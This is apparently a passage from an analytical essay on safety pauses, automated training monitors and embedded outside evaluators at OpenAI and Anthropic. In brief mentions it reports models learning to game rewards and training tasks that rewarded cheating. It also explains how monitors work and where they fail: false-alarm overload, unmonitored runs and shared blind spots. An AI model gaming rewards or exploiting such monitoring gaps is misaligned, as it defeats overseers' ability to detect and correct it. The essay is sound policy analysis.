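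| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning (August) | 2 weeks | Missing safeguards | Hardly |
| OpenAI holds its largest run (August) | At least 10 days after the announcement | Missing evidence of safe behaviour | Hardly |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training (August) | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Missing safeguards, then a queue for manual review | Only the queue |
| OpenAI pauses tool use by its top models (September) | No end date given | Missing safeguards | Hardly |
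| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Open-ended | The model failed its tests | No |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining (November) | At least 6 weeks | Missing safeguards | Hardly |

Most of the time went into building new safeguards. Of the five parts of delay, this is closest to rework. Faster agreement would not have replaced work such as disconnecting OpenAI's research computers from the internet.

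However, AI can shorten these delays by doing engineering work. Both companies use their models to attack their own containment systems and find weaknesses. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But AI also speeds up rivals' training. If AI halves both a two-week pause and a 90-day development cycle, the pause still takes up the same share of the cycle.

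The April freeze happened because Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. Software reviewed every task, but a person had to rule on each one it flagged, and flawed tasks piled up faster than staff could fix or remove them. Some of the flawed tasks rewarded cheating, which Anthropic considers a disproportionately large cause of misbehaviour in its models. Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired task to pass review again. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the tasks.

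Better triage might have prevented some of that queue. Reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training longer. Anthropic is making warnings harder to dismiss, which will probably slow review. The February case caused much less delay. Staff noticed that a model was learning to game its rewards and went back to a copy from three days earlier.

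None of the companies has publicly blamed paperwork or a dispute between departments. That is weak evidence, since companies seldom publicize their internal disputes. A dispute over whether to pause would delay the pause while the risky work continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heads of ethics and safety systems had left by mid-August, along with other staff who had worked on safety. Their departures don't prove that anyone had argued for an earlier pause. If anyone did, an AI mediator would have been useful mainly for starting the pause sooner.

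### What the automated monitors do

OpenAI and Anthropic now rely on software to monitor models during training and testing. At OpenAI, simple detectors continuously monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the equivalent software blocks the suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

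These systems stop work when reviewers are unsure, so an overloaded team delays tasks instead of letting them through. False alarms add to the load. Suppose software watches 100,000 tasks a day, 10 of them dangerous. If it catches nine of those and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000, staff get about 109 alerts a day, only nine of them real. People who clear a hundred false alarms a day will be tempted to clear the real ones too, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did.

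Monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use when they run. If running those models takes up half of the computing in a training run, monitoring adds 10%, so a 30-day run takes 33 days on the same machines. A two-week pause causes as much delay as monitoring 140 days of such training. A company that expects even a couple of long pauses a year has a commercial reason to monitor.

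The incidents exposed gaps in monitoring. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools. Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of test transcripts afterwards, and its incidents happened on a partner's systems. A more accurate monitor would not have helped where no monitor was running.

OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models. The earlier evidence on correlated errors is a reason for caution, because a company's models may share blind spots with the models they watch. Detectors that read a model's internal activity could help, because they may make different mistakes from detectors that read what it writes. In their accounts, neither company reports what share of planted violations its monitors catch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring once and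 may do so again.

### Getting rivals to accept the same checks

A safety delay helps a company's rivals only if they aren't delayed too. In Gan's model of three companies racing for a prize, delaying all of them equally changed nobody's chances of winning. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause some of its work, and other developers should be told and do the same. They would resume once they met agreed safety thresholds.

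An open letter in 2023 asked all AI labs to pause large training runs for six months and collected tens of thousands of signatures. According to Lawfare, no lab paused because none could be confident that the others would follow. Competition authorities may also see an agreement to slow down as collusion.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that each leading developer give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, a step a company can take alone. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to reach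 agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match it.

This kind of check could be thorough and still fairly quick. Outside testers used to see a model mainly just before release, when every day of testing delayed the launch. Embedded evaluators can work during training, like GitLab's parallel reviews. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also argues for the change on safety grounds, because a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, and many risks depend on company procedures that no test of the finished model can examine. Apollo evaluates models and would get work from the change, but the summer's incidents support its argument.

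The evaluators can investigate and report, but the company still decides whether to train or launch. Their influence depends on whether customers, regulators or the company's own staff act on what they publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Six METR staff get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, excluding user data, legal material and the design of the models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can't forbid METR from publishing, but it can ask for cuts within categories fixed in advance.

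Review capacity is the obvious limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs warns that six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents. Six people working 40 hours a week have 240 hours in total. If they spend half of that time designing their own tests, and properly reviewing one training decision takes eight hours, they can review 15 decisions a week. They would do better to choose those 15 themselves, partly at random, than to let the company choose.

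### What a matching pledge delivered

Altman made his promise within a day, but the contracts took 65 days. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic had needed 33 days. The companies had to settle what outsiders could see and publish, and AI tools could help draft those terms. Among these cases, this is the clearest delay that better coordination might have shortened. But some of it probably came from real conflict over trade secrets, and Apollo also had to assemble a team.

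Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the promised employee-like access. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. OpenAI may ask for cuts to protect confidential information but not because it dislikes a finding. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is a sensible protection for a voluntary deal.

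Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators' access would be less useful even under the same contracts, whatever the reason for the firings.

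An AI auditor of the kind Forethought proposes might ease the conflict over secrets, since it could read everything and report only its conclusions. But an auditor capable enough to understand a leading model's training would probably run on a model from one of the few companies that build such models. Anthropic would be very unlikely to give its training records to OpenAI's model, and outsiders would have little reason to trust Claude's audit of Anthropic.

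### Voluntary limits and legal ones

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that voluntary good practice can spread. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then take more interest in it. OpenAI's partial match is some evidence for this, but Anthropic's policy change in February is evidence of pressure in the opposite direction. Amodei presents Anthropic's new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could easily end them.

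Anthropic is experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants a law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. The delay gives people time to study the new model, so shortening it would defeat the purpose unless they could also study the model faster.

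In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, about the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. These totals overstate the delay, because researchers could use each model to help develop the next while they wait.

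Anthropic's rivals have not promised the same wait. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed pacing but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would not reduce the risks inside the companies. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. One morning's price is poor evidence of how investors viewed the wait, and the essay also described Anthropic replacing outside software with its own, which sent some software companies' shares down.

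Some critics object to companies setting the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A speed limit on every company could suit a leader who fears being overtaken. But Amodei now also says that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation alone. He wants mandatory audits and an authority that could block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

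A legal veto of that kind would bind every American developer, and no chief executive could drop it when a competitor got ahead. It would not bind Chinese companies, which Amodei would restrain through controls on chip exports. If four companies each submitted a new model every two months, the authority would receive 24 a year. If each review took one team six weeks, it would need about three teams working year-round. A regulator short of expert staff, as the NRC is now, would either hold up every developer or approve models it had not properly examined.
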